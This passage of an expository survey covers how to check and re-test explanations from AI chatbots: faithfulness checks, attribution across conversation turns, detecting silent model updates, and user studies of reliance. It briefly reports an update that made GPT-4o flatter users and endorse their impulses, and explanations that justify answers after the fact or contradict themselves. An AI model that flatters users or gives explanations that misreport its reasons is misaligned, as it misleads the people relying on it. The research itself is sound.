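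Automatic checks can catch part of this. In *An Agentic Approach to Generating XAI-Narratives* (He and Martens, 2026), a language model extracts the order, direction and value of each feature from a finished explanation. Ordinary code compares them with the SHAP table and sends any mismatches back to the model that wrote the explanation. With Claude Sonnet 4.5 in every role, two revisions reduced the number of explanations with errors from 30 to 3 out of 100. Adding a second critic to make the prose smoother made the order of the features less accurate on four of the five data sets. The check covers only order, direction and value, so an invented account of why a feature matters would pass.

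Lay users may not notice errors in explanations written by a language model. Feustel, Rach and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Reliability of Large Language Model-Generated Explanations in Dialogue-Based XAI*, took 20 template-based replies from recorded dialogues about loans and diabetes and had an OpenAI model write alternatives. AI experts rated the templates 4.54 out of 5 for factual correctness and the model's replies 3.82, while lay raters' scores for the two did not differ significantly. For replies about SHAP values, the experts rated the templates 4.55 and the model's replies 2.35. The system's SHAP chart had a flipped axis, so that positive bars pointed towards a good outcome, and the model sometimes misinterpreted the bars even though the prompt explained this.

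The overall ratings are weak evidence, because the experts' agreement on factual correctness was only 0.02, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. Their agreement on the SHAP replies was higher, at 0.30, and the difference in ratings was much larger, but there were only five such replies.

### Measuring the second link

*Simplifying Outcomes of Language Model Component Analyses with ELIA* (Eidt and Feldhus, 2026) presents a web application, ELIA, that analyses the language model OLMo 2 and uses a larger model, Qwen2.5-VL, to describe the resulting charts. Qwen then lists the factual claims in its description. Code checks the numerical claims against the data behind the chart, and Qwen itself judges the more general ones.

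For saliency, a gradient-based attribution method, 59 of 68 claims (87 per cent) passed. Across all three attribution methods, 181 of 204 claims (89 per cent) passed, and the pass rate for ELIA's other analyses was between 92 and 100 per cent.

The checker accepted some claims too easily. It verified the claim that the model "recognized the need to start a new sentence" after a full stop because the relevant tokens had attribution scores above 0.16. A high score is evidence that the full stop influenced the output, but not that the model recognised a need to start a new sentence. The share of claims that the analysis supports may therefore be lower than 87 per cent.

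Nguyen and colleagues instead used human judgement to compare SimXAI's replies with the correct function outputs. They found that 93.6 per cent of replies were faithful in one subject area and 91.5 per cent in another. They stress that this covers only the second link, from function output to reply, so a faithful reply can still repeat a misleading analysis.

To see how the links combine, suppose that 85 per cent of an analysis's claims are true of the model, an invented figure, and that the words repeat 87 per cent of them correctly. If a and b are the two rates, the share of claims for which both links hold must lie within these limits:

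a + b − 1 ≤ share ≤ the smaller of a and b

Here the share is between 72 and 85 per cent. If the two kinds of error are independent, it is 0.85 × 0.87, or 74 per cent. If the system also chooses the right function for only 86 per cent of questions, and these errors are independent too, the share falls to about 64 per cent.

The two kinds of error are probably not independent, because language models tend to rewrite results that seem surprising. If the surprising results are mostly mistakes in the analysis, the errors overlap and the share moves towards 85 per cent, but if they are mostly correct, it moves towards 72 per cent. When the analysis gets a direction wrong and the writer reverses it, the user reads a true statement by accident. If the errors were independent, this would happen for about 2 per cent of claims about direction.

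The calculation requires the share of claims that are correct at each link. For the first link, researchers often report a rank correlation or the result of a deletion test instead, and a correlation of 0.85 does not mean that 85 per cent of claims are true. To get a usable figure, a researcher could run the whole system on a transparent model, such as the review classifier, and count how many statements in the final text are true.

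### What counts as the input in a conversation

Many turns into a conversation, the chatbot suggested a smaller lender, so its input included tool results and its own earlier replies as well as the system prompt and the customer's messages.

Like the intercept in the review classifier, a hidden system prompt shifts the answers but never appears in the ranked list. Suppose the prompt includes an instruction to favour small lenders. An outsider can measure the effect of deleting each of the customer's sentences, but the instruction stays in place throughout. The scores correctly describe what the customer's words contributed under that prompt, but they omit what may be the main reason for the advice.

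The chatbot's earlier replies can also influence later ones. Huang, Choshen and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?*, give an example from a real conversation about programming. A user received code for one method of mapping data and later asked for a different one. The model carried over a setting from the old code, which caused a bug, a problem the researchers call context pollution. When they removed the earlier reply from the input, the new code was correct.

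The same procedure can test whether an answer depended on earlier replies. Huang and colleagues kept the user's messages but replaced each of the assistant's replies with a placeholder. In other runs they kept only the last exchange or deleted the whole history. They compared the quality of the answers, but someone seeking an explanation would count how often a particular piece of advice appears with each version of the history. The history often won't matter much, since 36.4 per cent of the later user messages they studied made sense on their own.

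Deleting text from an early turn requires a further choice. Suppose a user pastes in the hotel review, the chatbot calls it "probably fake", and the user then asks whether to book. In this invented case, the chatbot advises against booking 80 per cent of the time after a verdict of "fake" and 20 per cent of the time after a verdict of "genuine". The chatbot always says "fake" when the review contains the sentence of praise, and says it 40 per cent of the time when that sentence is deleted.

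| Change to the conversation | Advice against booking |
|---|---|
| None | 80% |
| Delete the praise, keep the old verdict | 80% |
| Delete the praise, let the chatbot give a new verdict | 44% |

The praise has zero direct effect on the advice (second row). Its total effect is 36 percentage points, all of it through the verdict (third row). Most users who ask why they got the advice would want the total effect, but an explainer that treats the whole transcript as fixed input measures only the direct effect.

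### Tracing an answer back through earlier turns

*Tokengeist* (Tang, Barke and Agarwal, 2026) shows how attribution can go wrong in longer conversations. In one example, an airline's chatbot tells a customer that travel insurance will provide a full refund. The claim depends on the customer's health, mentioned five turns earlier, and on an insurance record the chatbot had looked up much earlier. An ordinary attribution method gave its highest score to the turn just before the claim, although that turn confirmed a cancellation and didn't mention insurance.

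Tokengeist applies an attribution method repeatedly. It first finds the turns that most influenced the claim, then traces each one back. If the chatbot wrote the turn, Tokengeist finds the earlier text that influenced it. If a tool produced the turn, Tokengeist goes back to the request that called the tool. It stops when it reaches anything from the user or the system prompt.

The researchers tested this on 685 conversations. In the airline and retail conversations, the two strongest attribution methods found 18 per cent of the original sources on average when applied once, and 87 per cent when applied repeatedly. A version that only compared the wording of turns, with no access to any model's workings, also improved, from 40 to 77 per cent. A method can therefore score highly by matching text, without evidence about what the model used.

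The reference answers have the same limitation. Language models produced them by reading the transcripts, and people checked only a sample. GPT-4.1 wrote the chatbot's side of the airline and retail conversations, but the attention weights came from smaller open models. The results are therefore better evidence of where the information appears in the transcript than of what caused GPT-4.1's answers.

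In a closer test, two of the open models rewrote the chatbot's turns and then traced the sources of their own text. Repeating attribution with attention weights raised the share of sources found from about 30 to 90 per cent. But the researchers could use only 398 of the 3,099 claims for one model and 319 for the other, because the rest of a conversation often stops making sense once an earlier reply changes. Anyone measuring total effects in a long conversation will face the same problem.

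A researcher with access to a model's internal activity can also summarise each turn before tracing influences. Der, Kamath and Thompson (2026), in *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution*, average the activity over a whole turn and break the average into about 128 labelled features. The usual method finds about that many for every token, so a 351-token turn would have about 45,000 entries. In one example, a model wrongly gave 95 as the highest number below 100 without the digit 9. The turn's features included one for incorrect answers to such puzzles, while the token-level features identified only the topic of numbers and digits. The researchers chose this example for its contrast, so it doesn't show how often the method helps.

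### How a follow-up question changes the explanation

TalkToModel runs the same analysis and fills the same template each time it receives the same command. A chatbot's explanation of its own answer can change with the wording of the question, so "Why did you say it was fake?" and "Was it because the review mentions Chicago?" may produce different reasons for calling the same review fake.

To measure how the wording of a follow-up question affects the explanation, a researcher can save the conversation just after the verdict and start separate branches from that point. Suppose the chatbot mentions Chicago in 3 of 20 branches that ask "why?", and agrees that Chicago mattered in 15 of 20 that ask about it directly. The branches are identical up to the follow-up, and a difference this large is unlikely to be chance, so the wording must have changed the explanation. Both explanations could still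 be consistent, because Chicago could be a minor reason that the chatbot mentions only when asked about it. Removing "Chicago" from the review and collecting new verdicts would show whether it affected the verdict.

Follow-up questions are more useful when their answers could contradict the explanation. For example, if the chatbot says a review is fake because it lacks detail about the room, the researcher can ask whether a review with precise details of the room could still be fake for the same reason. *Cross-Examiner* (2025) generates such questions automatically. At least two annotators gave the top score to more than 55 per cent of the usable questions from its best versions, which combined a language model with symbolic rules. The share was less than half for a language model alone.

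*Firm or Fickle?* (2025) tests whether models keep their answers when users challenge them, focusing on answers that were initially correct because a model should abandon a wrong one. Applying this test to explanations requires knowing which explanation was right, so a model whose rule is known is the best place to start.

Consistency within one conversation can also be misleading. When a chatbot answers a second question about its reasons, its first explanation is part of the input, and the chatbot may simply repeat it. To check for this, the researcher should ask the second question in two copies of the conversation, one that keeps the first explanation and one that replaces it with a placeholder. If the two explanations agree 90 per cent of the time in the first case and 50 per cent in the second, much of the apparent consistency came from having the first explanation in the input.

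## Re-testing explanations when the system is updated

Asking a chatbot to explain an earlier answer in a saved conversation works only if the model that gave the answer is still available. When OpenAI withdrew its GPT-5.1 models from ChatGPT in March 2026, existing conversations automatically switched to newer models, according to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*. A user who reopened an old conversation to ask why the chatbot had called a hotel review fake would have received an explanation from a different model than the one that judged the review.

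### What can change, and what a user can see

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update to GPT-4o that made the model flatter users and endorse their doubts and impulses. OpenAI finished releasing the update on 25 April 2025 without announcing it in advance, and most of its own tests had looked good. On the night of 27 April it changed the system prompt to limit the damage, and the next day it began restoring the previous version. Someone who tested an explanation on 23 April and again on 30 April would have tested the same version both times and missed the update in between. OpenAI had made five major updates to GPT-4o in about a year, all under the same name.

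Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes three changes to its programming assistant in spring 2026. Anthropic lowered the default reasoning effort on 4 March. From 26 March, a bug kept deleting the model's earlier reasoning from any session that had once been idle for over an hour, so the model answered questions about old edits without the reasoning behind them. On 16 April, a new instruction limited final responses to 100 words unless the task needed more. None of these changes affected the API, so a researcher testing explanations there would have missed them.

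The table gives an example of each kind of change, taken from the companies' own notices, including OpenAI's *GPT-6 and other models in ChatGPT*.

| What changed | Example | What a user could notice |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | GPT-4o, April 2025 | more flattery under the same model name |
| System prompt | new default personality for GPT-5.2 Instant, January 2026 | a chattier tone and a release note |
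| Reasoning time | OpenAI accidentally cut GPT-5.2's "Extended" setting in January 2026 | less reasoning, and a release note after the repair in February |
| Routing | on one ChatGPT plan, reaching the GPT-6 Pro limit switches the user to GPT-5.6 | a different model in mid-conversation |
| Conversation history | Claude Code, March 2026 | forgetfulness and repetition |
| Tools | OpenAI removed the canvas editor from GPT-5.5, May 2026 | a missing feature |
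| Filters | real-time checks on some biology and security questions to GPT-5.6 | a refusal or an extra check |

Some changes affect only some users. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Defaults Free Users to Cheapest Model to Cut Back on Costs* reports that in December 2025 OpenAI stopped automatically sending free users' harder questions to a more powerful model.

API users can look for changes themselves. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, sent the single letter "x" to 189 API endpoints every hour and recorded the log-probabilities of the first token of the reply. These wobble slightly even when nothing has changed, because the provider's hardware and other users' requests affect the arithmetic. The researchers therefore compared averages over two periods:

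S = (1/n) Σ |ā₁(w) − ā₂(w)|

Here n is the number of different tokens w observed, and ā₁(w) and ā₂(w) are each token's average log-probability in the two periods. In laboratory tests, the method could detect a single step of fine-tuning. Hourly checks would cost $0.14 a year at GPT-4.1's prices, versus $146 for a method that compares longer replies.

The field study found 37 suspected changes over more than four months. Of these, 34 affected models with public weights, which users might expect to be the most stable. The study found none in OpenAI's 19 endpoints, but it used a much stricter threshold than the laboratory tests and would have missed small changes. No provider confirmed a change. Two replied that they could not share details, and one of those added that it makes changes regularly.

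Only 23 per cent of the working endpoints on OpenRouter returned the log-probabilities needed for the first method of detecting model changes. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) presents a method that needs only the output text. It searches for prompts on which the model is about equally likely to produce different first tokens, so that even a tiny change to the model shifts which one it produces. Either method can prompt a researcher to re-test an explanation, but neither identifies what changed or whether the explanation still holds.

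### GPT-4 and the prime numbers

*How Is ChatGPT’s Behavior Changing over Time?* (2023) was an early measurement of how much a chatbot's answers drift. Chen, Zaharia and Zou asked the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4 whether each of 1,000 numbers was prime, and told them to think step by step. Accuracy fell from 84.0 to 51.1 per cent. The average reply shrank from 638 characters to 4 because the June version usually gave only the answer, so anyone who had been reading the steps as an explanation no longer had one.

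The change in GPT-3.5 was less obvious. Given the same prompt, it tended to write "No" before reasoning in March, but reasoned first in June. The June reasoning could therefore affect the answer, whereas the March reasoning was usually a justification written afterward.

The first version of Chen and colleagues' study tested only prime numbers. *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* reported that, on 500 composite numbers, the March version of GPT-4 almost always guessed "prime" and the June version almost always guessed "composite". On this view, the model's default guess had changed, but not its ability to identify primes. The essay also criticized Chen and colleagues for scoring code by whether it ran exactly as returned, so correct code failed if the model added a helpful sentence around it.

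The figures above come from the revised study, which added 500 composite numbers. The March version classified 70 per cent of those correctly, so it was not just guessing "prime" every time. The two results probably differ because the critics left out numbers with a factor below 30, while the revised set included easy cases such as even numbers.

The criticism was right about the June version, which answered "composite" to 98.7 per cent of the questions. The explanation that the model answers "composite" whatever the number therefore fits nearly all of that version's answers, but only 36 per cent of the March version's. Accuracy fell by only 33 percentage points even though 63 per cent of the answers changed, because many answers about composite numbers went from wrong to right.

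### Why comparing answers is not enough

Suppose an explanation predicted 85 per cent of a chatbot's yes-or-no answers, and an update changes 12 per cent of them. If the explanation had predicted all the changed answers correctly, its accuracy falls to 73 per cent. If it had got all of them wrong, its accuracy rises to 97 per cent. In general, if a is the old accuracy and c is the share of answers that changed, the new accuracy a′ lies within these limits:

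|a − c| ≤ a′ ≤ 1 − |1 − a − c|

If the changes are unrelated to whether the explanation was right before, the new accuracy is 0.85 × 0.88 + 0.15 × 0.12, or about 77 per cent. With more than two possible answers, it may be impossible to reach the upper limit, because an answer can change and still not match the prediction.

These limits apply when a researcher knows only how many answers changed, perhaps from a provider's own comparison. If she has stored the explanation's predictions, she can check them directly against the new answers. Some of the 12 per cent may also be sampling noise, so she needs to know how many answers change when she asks the old version the same questions twice.

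An update can also change the reasons for an answer without changing the answer. The table shows how the original classifier and a refitted one score the invented hotel review from earlier.

| Term | Old contribution | New contribution | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| intercept | −0.2 | −0.2 | 0 |
| "chicago" | +1.1 | +0.3 | −0.8 |
| "floor" | −0.9 | −0.9 | 0 |
| "my husband" | +0.6 | +1.4 | +0.8 |
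| "great location" | −0.4 | −0.4 | 0 |
| "great" | +0.3 | +0.3 | 0 |
| Log-odds of "fake" | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |

The old and new classifiers label the review fake with the same probability. Deleting "Chicago" lowers the old classifier's score to −0.6, which reverses its classification, but it lowers the new classifier's score only to 0.2, so the new classifier still labels the review fake. Running both classifiers on the original review again would not reveal this difference.

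Hemmat and Fatemi (2025) use the same subtraction to audit updates in *Delta-Audit*. They compared 45 pairs of small classical models. Within each pair, they used the same baseline and scored the same answer, because otherwise the difference in attributions could come from the explainer. They measured how many of the top ten features the two models shared, and how closely the changes in attribution added up to the change in score. Trivial updates, such as a different search routine that finds the same neighbours, left the top ten identical. Deeper changes to how a model draws its boundaries changed the attributions much more.

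Two lists of features can overlap heavily just because the dataset has few features. One of the datasets has only 13, so any two lists of ten features must share at least seven. Researchers should work out how much two random lists would overlap before treating a high figure as evidence of stability.

There is evidence of the same problem in neural networks. Elangovan and Ting (2026), in *Explanation Stability Is a Property of the Model–Method Pair, Not the Model*, studied three chest X-ray classifiers before and after fine-tuning. They kept only the 2,430 images that all three classified correctly at both stages, and measured how much the highlighted regions overlapped between stages, where 1 means identical regions. The table gives the average overlap for two highlighting methods.

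| Classifier | LayerCAM | Grad-CAM++ |
|---|---|---|
| InceptionV3 | 0.78 | 0.64 |
| DenseNet201 | 0.70 | 0.69 |
| ResNet50V2 | 0.52 | 0.38 |

The highlights moved even though every verdict stayed correct. Which classifier looked most stable depended on the explanation method, so a single method cannot show that a model's reasons stayed the same after an update. The fine-tuning was substantial because it trained layers that the first stage had frozen. A minor update might move the highlights less.

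The explainer itself can add noise. *Reliable Explanations or Random Noise?* (2026) warns that explainers based on random samples, such as some forms of SHAP, may give quite different attributions for successive versions of a model even when its predictions are stable. Running the explainer twice on the old version shows how much the attributions vary when the model hasn't changed.

### A procedure for re-testing

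A researcher can deal with most of these problems by preparing before the update arrives.

1. Record the full model name, the date, and whether the test used the app or the API. Add the subscription plan, temperature, reasoning setting, tools and any known system prompt, and save whole transcripts.
2. Keep a fixed set of questions, including edited versions that separate rival explanations, such as the review without "Chicago". Draw a fresh set from the same source each time. Chauvin and colleagues point out that a provider could recognise monitoring prompts and keep its replies to them constant, and old questions can also end up in training data.
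3. Run the fixed set twice on the current version to measure the noise in both answers and explanations.
4. After an update, collect new answers first and compare them with the explanation's stored predictions.
5. Produce new attributions or self-explanations, and compare them separately for questions whose answers stayed the same. *Robust Explanations for User Trust in Enterprise NLP Systems* (2026) uses this filter for altered inputs, so that a changed explanation is not just the result of a changed answer.
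6. Repeat the faithfulness test, including any check that the test itself works. Zaman and Srivastava found that a metric can work on one model and fail on another, so a researcher cannot assume that it will survive an update.

She should also decide beforehand how large a drop will retire the explanation, because it is tempting to excuse a bad result afterwards. Suppose she sets the limit at 5 percentage points and has 400 fixed questions, of which the explanation predicted 340 correctly. After the update, 45 predictions that had been right are wrong, and 3 that had been wrong are right. If b and g are these two counts and n is the number of questions, the drop and its 95 per cent margin of error are

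(b − g)/n ± 1.96 × √(b + g − (b − g)²/n) / n

This gives 10.5 points, with a range from 7.3 to 13.7. The whole range is above 5, so she retires the explanation. If the range had included 5, she would have needed more questions.

If an update makes the chatbot give the same answer to most questions, a useless explanation can still meet a minimum for raw accuracy. The tester should therefore also set a minimum for how much more accurate the explanation is than always guessing that answer.

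Testers can compare the two versions side by side only while both are running. OpenAI promises at least six months' notice before it retires a generally available API model, unless safety or legal concerns require a faster change. It advises developers to run the same representative requests on the old model and its replacement. Preview models may get only two weeks' notice. An app update that keeps the old name may leave no period when both versions are available, in which case testers can compare the new version only with records made before the update.

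### What can be reused

The cheapest way to explain an updated chatbot is to reuse the old version's explanations. To check whether they still hold, a researcher can treat the old version as a proxy for the new one and apply the screening test that Liu, Yu and colleagues designed for cheaper models. The test requires only the stored explanations, the new version's outputs and enough money to generate new explanations for a sample of its answers. Liu, Yu and colleagues compared models of different sizes, so how often explanations still hold from one version of a chatbot to the next has yet to be measured.

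Researchers with access to a model's internal activity can also reuse labels for its concepts. Puri, Berend and colleagues (2025), in *Atlas-Alignment*, began with a "concept atlas", a large set of features from Google's Gemma 2 2B that already had descriptions such as "chess-related terminology". They ran the same 500,000 texts through Gemma and a second model and recorded how strongly each feature responded to each text. They then looked for the matrix T that best lines up the two sets of responses:

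minimise ‖A_s − A_c Tᵀ‖² subject to T Tᵀ = I

A_c holds the atlas's responses, and A_s holds the second model's. The condition on T allows rotation and reflection but no stretching. T maps a concept from the atlas to a direction in the second model, without anyone labeling that model's features. The researchers estimate that this cuts the cost of interpreting a new model by a factor of 10 to 100.

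One test used features of an instruction-tuned Llama 3.1 8B whose meanings were already known, and searched for each feature using texts about its meaning. The mean reciprocal rank was 0.97, compared with 0.015 for chance. The test included only 454 features, all with reliable descriptions, which made the search easier. Another test measured how well translated concepts picked out the same texts as the originals, using randomly chosen concepts from the atlas. Average precision was between 0.38 and 0.49, far above the chance level of 0.046 but well short of a perfect match.

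The method gave similar results on the base version of the same Llama model and on a version trained to imitate a reasoning model. These are the study's closest equivalent to successive versions of one chatbot. In steering experiments, adding a translated direction at several layers of the instruction-tuned model made its text express the intended concept far more often than adding a random direction did. But a translated label identifies only where a concept is represented, so to find out whether "deception" contributed to the verdict on the hotel review, a researcher would have to suppress that direction in the new version and ask for the verdict again.

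A researcher who has the weights of both versions can also run them on the same text and subtract the old version's internal activity from the new version's. This worked in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, but each model there was fine-tuned on one narrow subject. A commercial update combines many changes, so the difference is likely to be harder to interpret, though researchers could still use it to decide what to re-test first. If the activity differs most on text about travel, for example, explanations involving hotel reviews should be among the first.

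### Studies of models that no longer exist

OpenAI's *Deprecations* lists 26 March 2026 as the shutdown date for the March 2023 version of GPT-4, so outsiders can no longer repeat Chen and colleagues' comparison. OpenAI is due to shut down the original GPT-5 on 11 December 2026, and GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on 14 January 2027. Fine-tuned versions shut down with the model they are based on, so Plunkett and colleagues' experiment with planted preferences, which used fine-tuned versions of GPT-4o, will be impossible to repeat exactly after GPT-4o shuts down. Repeating it on a newer OpenAI model will also be difficult, because the company is closing its self-service fine-tuning to the last eligible customers on 6 January.

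A study of a withdrawn model can still show that something is possible. For example, Sherburn and colleagues' result for GPT-3 is still a counterexample to the claim that a model can state any rule it reliably follows. If a method failed on a withdrawn model, anyone who recommends it for a current chatbot needs new evidence. A measured rate, such as the share of GPT-4o's explanations that passed a test in 2024, applies only to the version tested and supports at most a rough expectation about its successors.

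Readers can check more from saved outputs than from a published average. Chen and colleagues released their prompts and the models' replies, so critics could see that the March version listed possible divisors without testing them. But an explanation is a claim about what would happen if the input were different, and an archive contains only the inputs someone tried. If nobody deleted "Chicago" from the input while the model was available, later readers cannot find out what it would have answered. Researchers who study a closed model should therefore save its answers to many altered inputs, including some they don't need to test their own hypothesis, along with log-probabilities where the API returns them.

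Researchers can also run the same experiment on a model with public weights and publish both results. Others can then repeat the experiment on the open model exactly and run new tests on it, provided they download the weights and run them on their own machines. A hosted copy may change without notice, and most of the changes that Chauvin and colleagues suspected were on endpoints that served open models under an unchanged name.

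## Testing whether users are helped, from n-gram lists to chatbots

Re-testing an explanation after an update shows whether it still describes the chatbot, but only experiments with people can show whether it helps those who read it. Researchers have run such experiments on word lists and on chatbots, though with different tasks and measures of success.

### Why the measures disagree

Some studies test whether people can predict or describe the model's behavior. Others count how often people decide correctly, or how often they follow the model's advice when it is right and when it is wrong. Following wrong advice is called over-reliance. Many studies also ask people how much they trust the system.

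For a yes-or-no decision, a simple formula connects accuracy with reliance:

accuracy = q × r + (1 − q) × (1 − w)

Here q is the share of advice that is right, r is how often the person follows right advice, and w is how often the person follows wrong advice. Suppose two people use the hotel review classifier, which is right 87 per cent of the time. The first follows every verdict and scores 87 per cent. The second shows much better judgement, following 80 per cent of the right verdicts and only 20 per cent of the wrong ones, but scores 80 per cent. With a model that is right 60 per cent of the time, the first person would score 60 per cent and the second would still score 80.

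When a model is much more accurate than its users, anything that makes them follow its answers more often raises their accuracy, whether or not they understand the model. Predicting what the model will answer is also a different skill from judging whether that answer is correct.

### Word highlights and fake reviews

In Lai and Tan's main experiment, 80 people recruited online for each condition judged whether 20 hotel reviews each were genuine or fake. Some saw the classifier's ten most heavily weighted words, shaded by importance.

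| What people saw with the review | Correct judgements |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 51.1% |
| The classifier's verdict | 61.9% |
| The verdict and two similar reviews | 69.7% |
| The verdict and shaded words | 72.5% |
| The verdict and a statement that the classifier is about 87% accurate | 74.6% |

Highlighting words without giving a verdict helped participants only slightly, and even this improvement may have come from the three practice reviews that everyone saw first. One participant noticed many highlighted uses of "my" in a fake practice review and then looked for the same pattern in other reviews.

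Shaded words helped much more when people also saw the verdict, but even randomly chosen shading made people significantly more likely to follow the verdict than no shading. People followed it 73.4 per cent of the time with random shading, compared with 78.7 per cent with the real highlights.

On the published averages, people shown the real highlights were 72.5 per cent accurate and agreed with the classifier 78.7 per cent of the time. Since the classifier is right 87 per cent of the time, they must have followed about 79 per cent of its right verdicts and about 74 per cent of its wrong ones. Lai and Tan found a statistically significant difference of this kind in only two of five conditions, and the real highlights were not one of them.

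Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025), in *Explanations are a Means to an End*, reanalysed the experiment by asking how much an explanation could help. They proved that an ideal decision-maker who can already see the text and the verdict gains nothing from an explanation computed from those two things, because it contains no new information. An explanation can help real people only because they do not extract everything from the text themselves. The most there is to gain is

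Δ = R(text) − R(nothing)

where R(text) is the best average score anyone could achieve by using the text, and R(nothing) is the best score without looking at it. Calculating R(text) requires grouping similar reviews together, because otherwise every review is unique and the ideal decision-maker could simply memorise the answers.

By this measure, people deciding without an explanation achieved only about a fifth of the possible improvement. Real highlights raised accuracy by 10 percentage points (95 per cent interval 7 to 13), similar reviews by 8 points (4 to 11) and random highlights by 7 points (3 to 10). Most of the gain from the real highlights may therefore have come from people following the classifier more often. Guo and colleagues describe the real highlights as LIME output, but Lai and Tan took them from the classifier's own weights, so the random highlights were being compared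 with an accurate account of which words carried the most weight.

The same analysis covered an earlier experiment in which people judged whether reviews of books and beer were positive. Explanations changed their accuracy by between −2 and +1 points. People already judge sentiment well, and the explanations added almost no useful information beyond what their decisions already reflected. A result on fake reviews therefore may not hold for another task with short reviews, even when the explanations still come from a classifier rather than a chatbot.

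An accurate list of words can also be hard to use. A reader who rejects every verdict with a strange-looking reason, such as "problems" in a favourable review, will reject some correct verdicts. Qu and colleagues found that general patterns taught people more than word lists did. Their test was stricter than Lai and Tan's because participants judged reviews without help and so could not pass by following the classifier.

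### Written explanations from chatbots

In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), Kim, Vaughan and colleagues gave 308 people eight factual questions each, such as whether more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil. An assistant called Theta answered each question and was correct half the time. Each answer came with an explanation, links to sources, both or neither. The researchers had prepared all the text in advance using ChatGPT and Perplexity, so participants could not reply to the assistant.

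The first two columns of figures below are the study's results. The last two give overall accuracy, calculated with the formula above, first for the study and then for an assistant that is right 90 per cent of the time, assuming people would follow it at the same rates.

| The answer came with | Followed right answers | Followed wrong answers | Accuracy, half the answers right | Accuracy, 90% right |
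|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 67.2% | 78.2% | 44.5% | 62.7% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | 47.7% | 72.1% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 52.6% | 69.2% |
| Both | 79.9% | 76.9% | 51.5% | 74.2% |

Explanations made people more likely to follow the assistant's answers, whether right or wrong, while sources made them more likely to follow right answers and less likely to follow wrong ones. Sources alone gave the best overall accuracy in the study, but an explanation with sources would match that option if the assistant were right about 57 per cent of the time, and would do better at 90 per cent. Explanations can therefore cause over-reliance and still improve decisions, depending on how often the assistant is right.

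Without an explanation or sources, people followed wrong answers more often than right ones, because the wrong answers tended to sound more likely. Kim and colleagues had chosen questions that fewer than half of a pilot group answered correctly, so the low accuracy figures may not be typical of chatbot use.

Three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. One said that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent. People followed wrong answers 69.7 per cent of the time when the explanation contradicted itself and 83.3 per cent when it did not. The contradictions arose naturally in three questions, so other features of those questions may explain part of the difference.

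Sources helped even though 189 of the 308 participants never opened one. When Theta was wrong, participants who opened a source were right 37.0 per cent of the time, compared with 24.2 per cent for those who had sources but did not open them. Participants chose whether to open a source, so some of this gap may exist because more careful people were more likely to do so.

Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, asked a narrower question: can people tell from an explanation whether an answer is right? Their 301 participants read answers from GPT-3.5, PaLM2 or a version of GPT-4o and estimated the chance that each was correct. The researchers then calculated how often a randomly chosen right answer received a higher estimate than a randomly chosen wrong one:

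AUC = P(estimate for a right answer > estimate for a wrong answer)

A score of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. People who read the models' ordinary explanations scored between 0.59 and 0.60. The models' own probabilities scored between 0.75 and 0.78, so the probabilities contained information about the models' likely mistakes that the explanations did not convey.

Longer explanations made people more confident but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. The AUC for telling them apart was 0.54 with long explanations, which had a median of 64 to 115 words depending on the model, and 0.57 with bare statements such as "I am somewhat sure that the answer is [A]".

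Steyvers and colleagues also had the models write explanations that sounded unsure, fairly sure or sure. When they analysed only the cases in which the wording happened to match the model's internal probability, people's estimates were noticeably more accurate. Participants also gave their own answers to the multiple-choice questions, but these did not improve. Most participants lacked the specialist knowledge to find a better answer when warned that the model might be wrong. When they overruled the model, they were right 33 per cent of the time, while the model had been right on 39 per cent of the same questions.

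### Explanations beside the evidence

*Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026) studied fact-checking with 208 people. Each person saw eight claims, each with an AI verdict, a certainty score and two documents they could open on the same screen. Half the verdicts were wrong. One group also read an explanation of the verdict, another read why the AI was more or less certain, and the third read a sentence restating the verdict and score instead of an explanation.

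| Explanation | Used right verdicts | Used wrong verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| Of the verdict | 76.1% | 39.5% |
| Of the uncertainty | 71.4% | 32.1% |
| None | 72.8% | 35.5% |

The type of explanation made no significant difference to reliance. In the group without explanations, 83 per cent opened all the documents, compared with 55 and 57 per cent in the other two groups. Explanations seem to have replaced some of the reading without making decisions clearly better or worse.

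The task differed from the one behind the finding that explanations increase over-reliance, so this result may not contradict it. Participants chose between using the AI's verdict and doing more research, so those with doubts did not have to commit to the opposite answer. The researchers switched to this question to draw attention back to the AI, because pilot participants, who judged the claims themselves, had focused so much on the documents that they ignored it. The documents were also easier to access than Kim and colleagues' links, and all but three participants opened at least one.

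Access to the documents may therefore have prevented over-reliance, but every group had access, so testing this would require another group without the documents.

Warren and colleagues give a correlation of +0.43 between reported trust and use of the AI's verdicts across all participants, but negative correlations within each of the three groups. The groups did not differ significantly on either measure, so combining them should not reverse the sign, and one set of figures is probably wrong.

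### Does conversation help?

A conversation could help people understand an explanation by letting them ask about what confuses them. Zhang, Yang and Li (2023), in *May I Ask a Follow-up Question?*, tested this with 120 people and three image classifiers. The classifiers gave the same answers for the pictures shown, but highlights showed that they relied on different parts of each picture. Participants had to choose which classifier would be most accurate on new pictures. Half then discussed the highlights with what they believed was a chatbot, while the others read about them for 15 minutes, and everyone repeated the test.

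Conversation significantly improved people's choices and their reported understanding and trust. Reading did not, and it made people less willing to accept the explanations. The supposed chatbot was a human expert, so although the result is good evidence that conversation can make highlights more useful, it doesn't show whether a language model can do the same.

*Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* (He, Aishwarya and Gadiraju, 2025) tested explanations delivered entirely by software. Each of the 306 participants judged ten loan applications and could revise each decision after seeing the prediction of a model that was right 70 per cent of the time. One group got no explanation. Another explored five kinds of explanation on a dashboard, and others got the same kinds through a chat menu or by typing questions to a GPT-4 assistant. One version of the chat menu also prompted participants to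 compare their own reasons with those given for the model's prediction.

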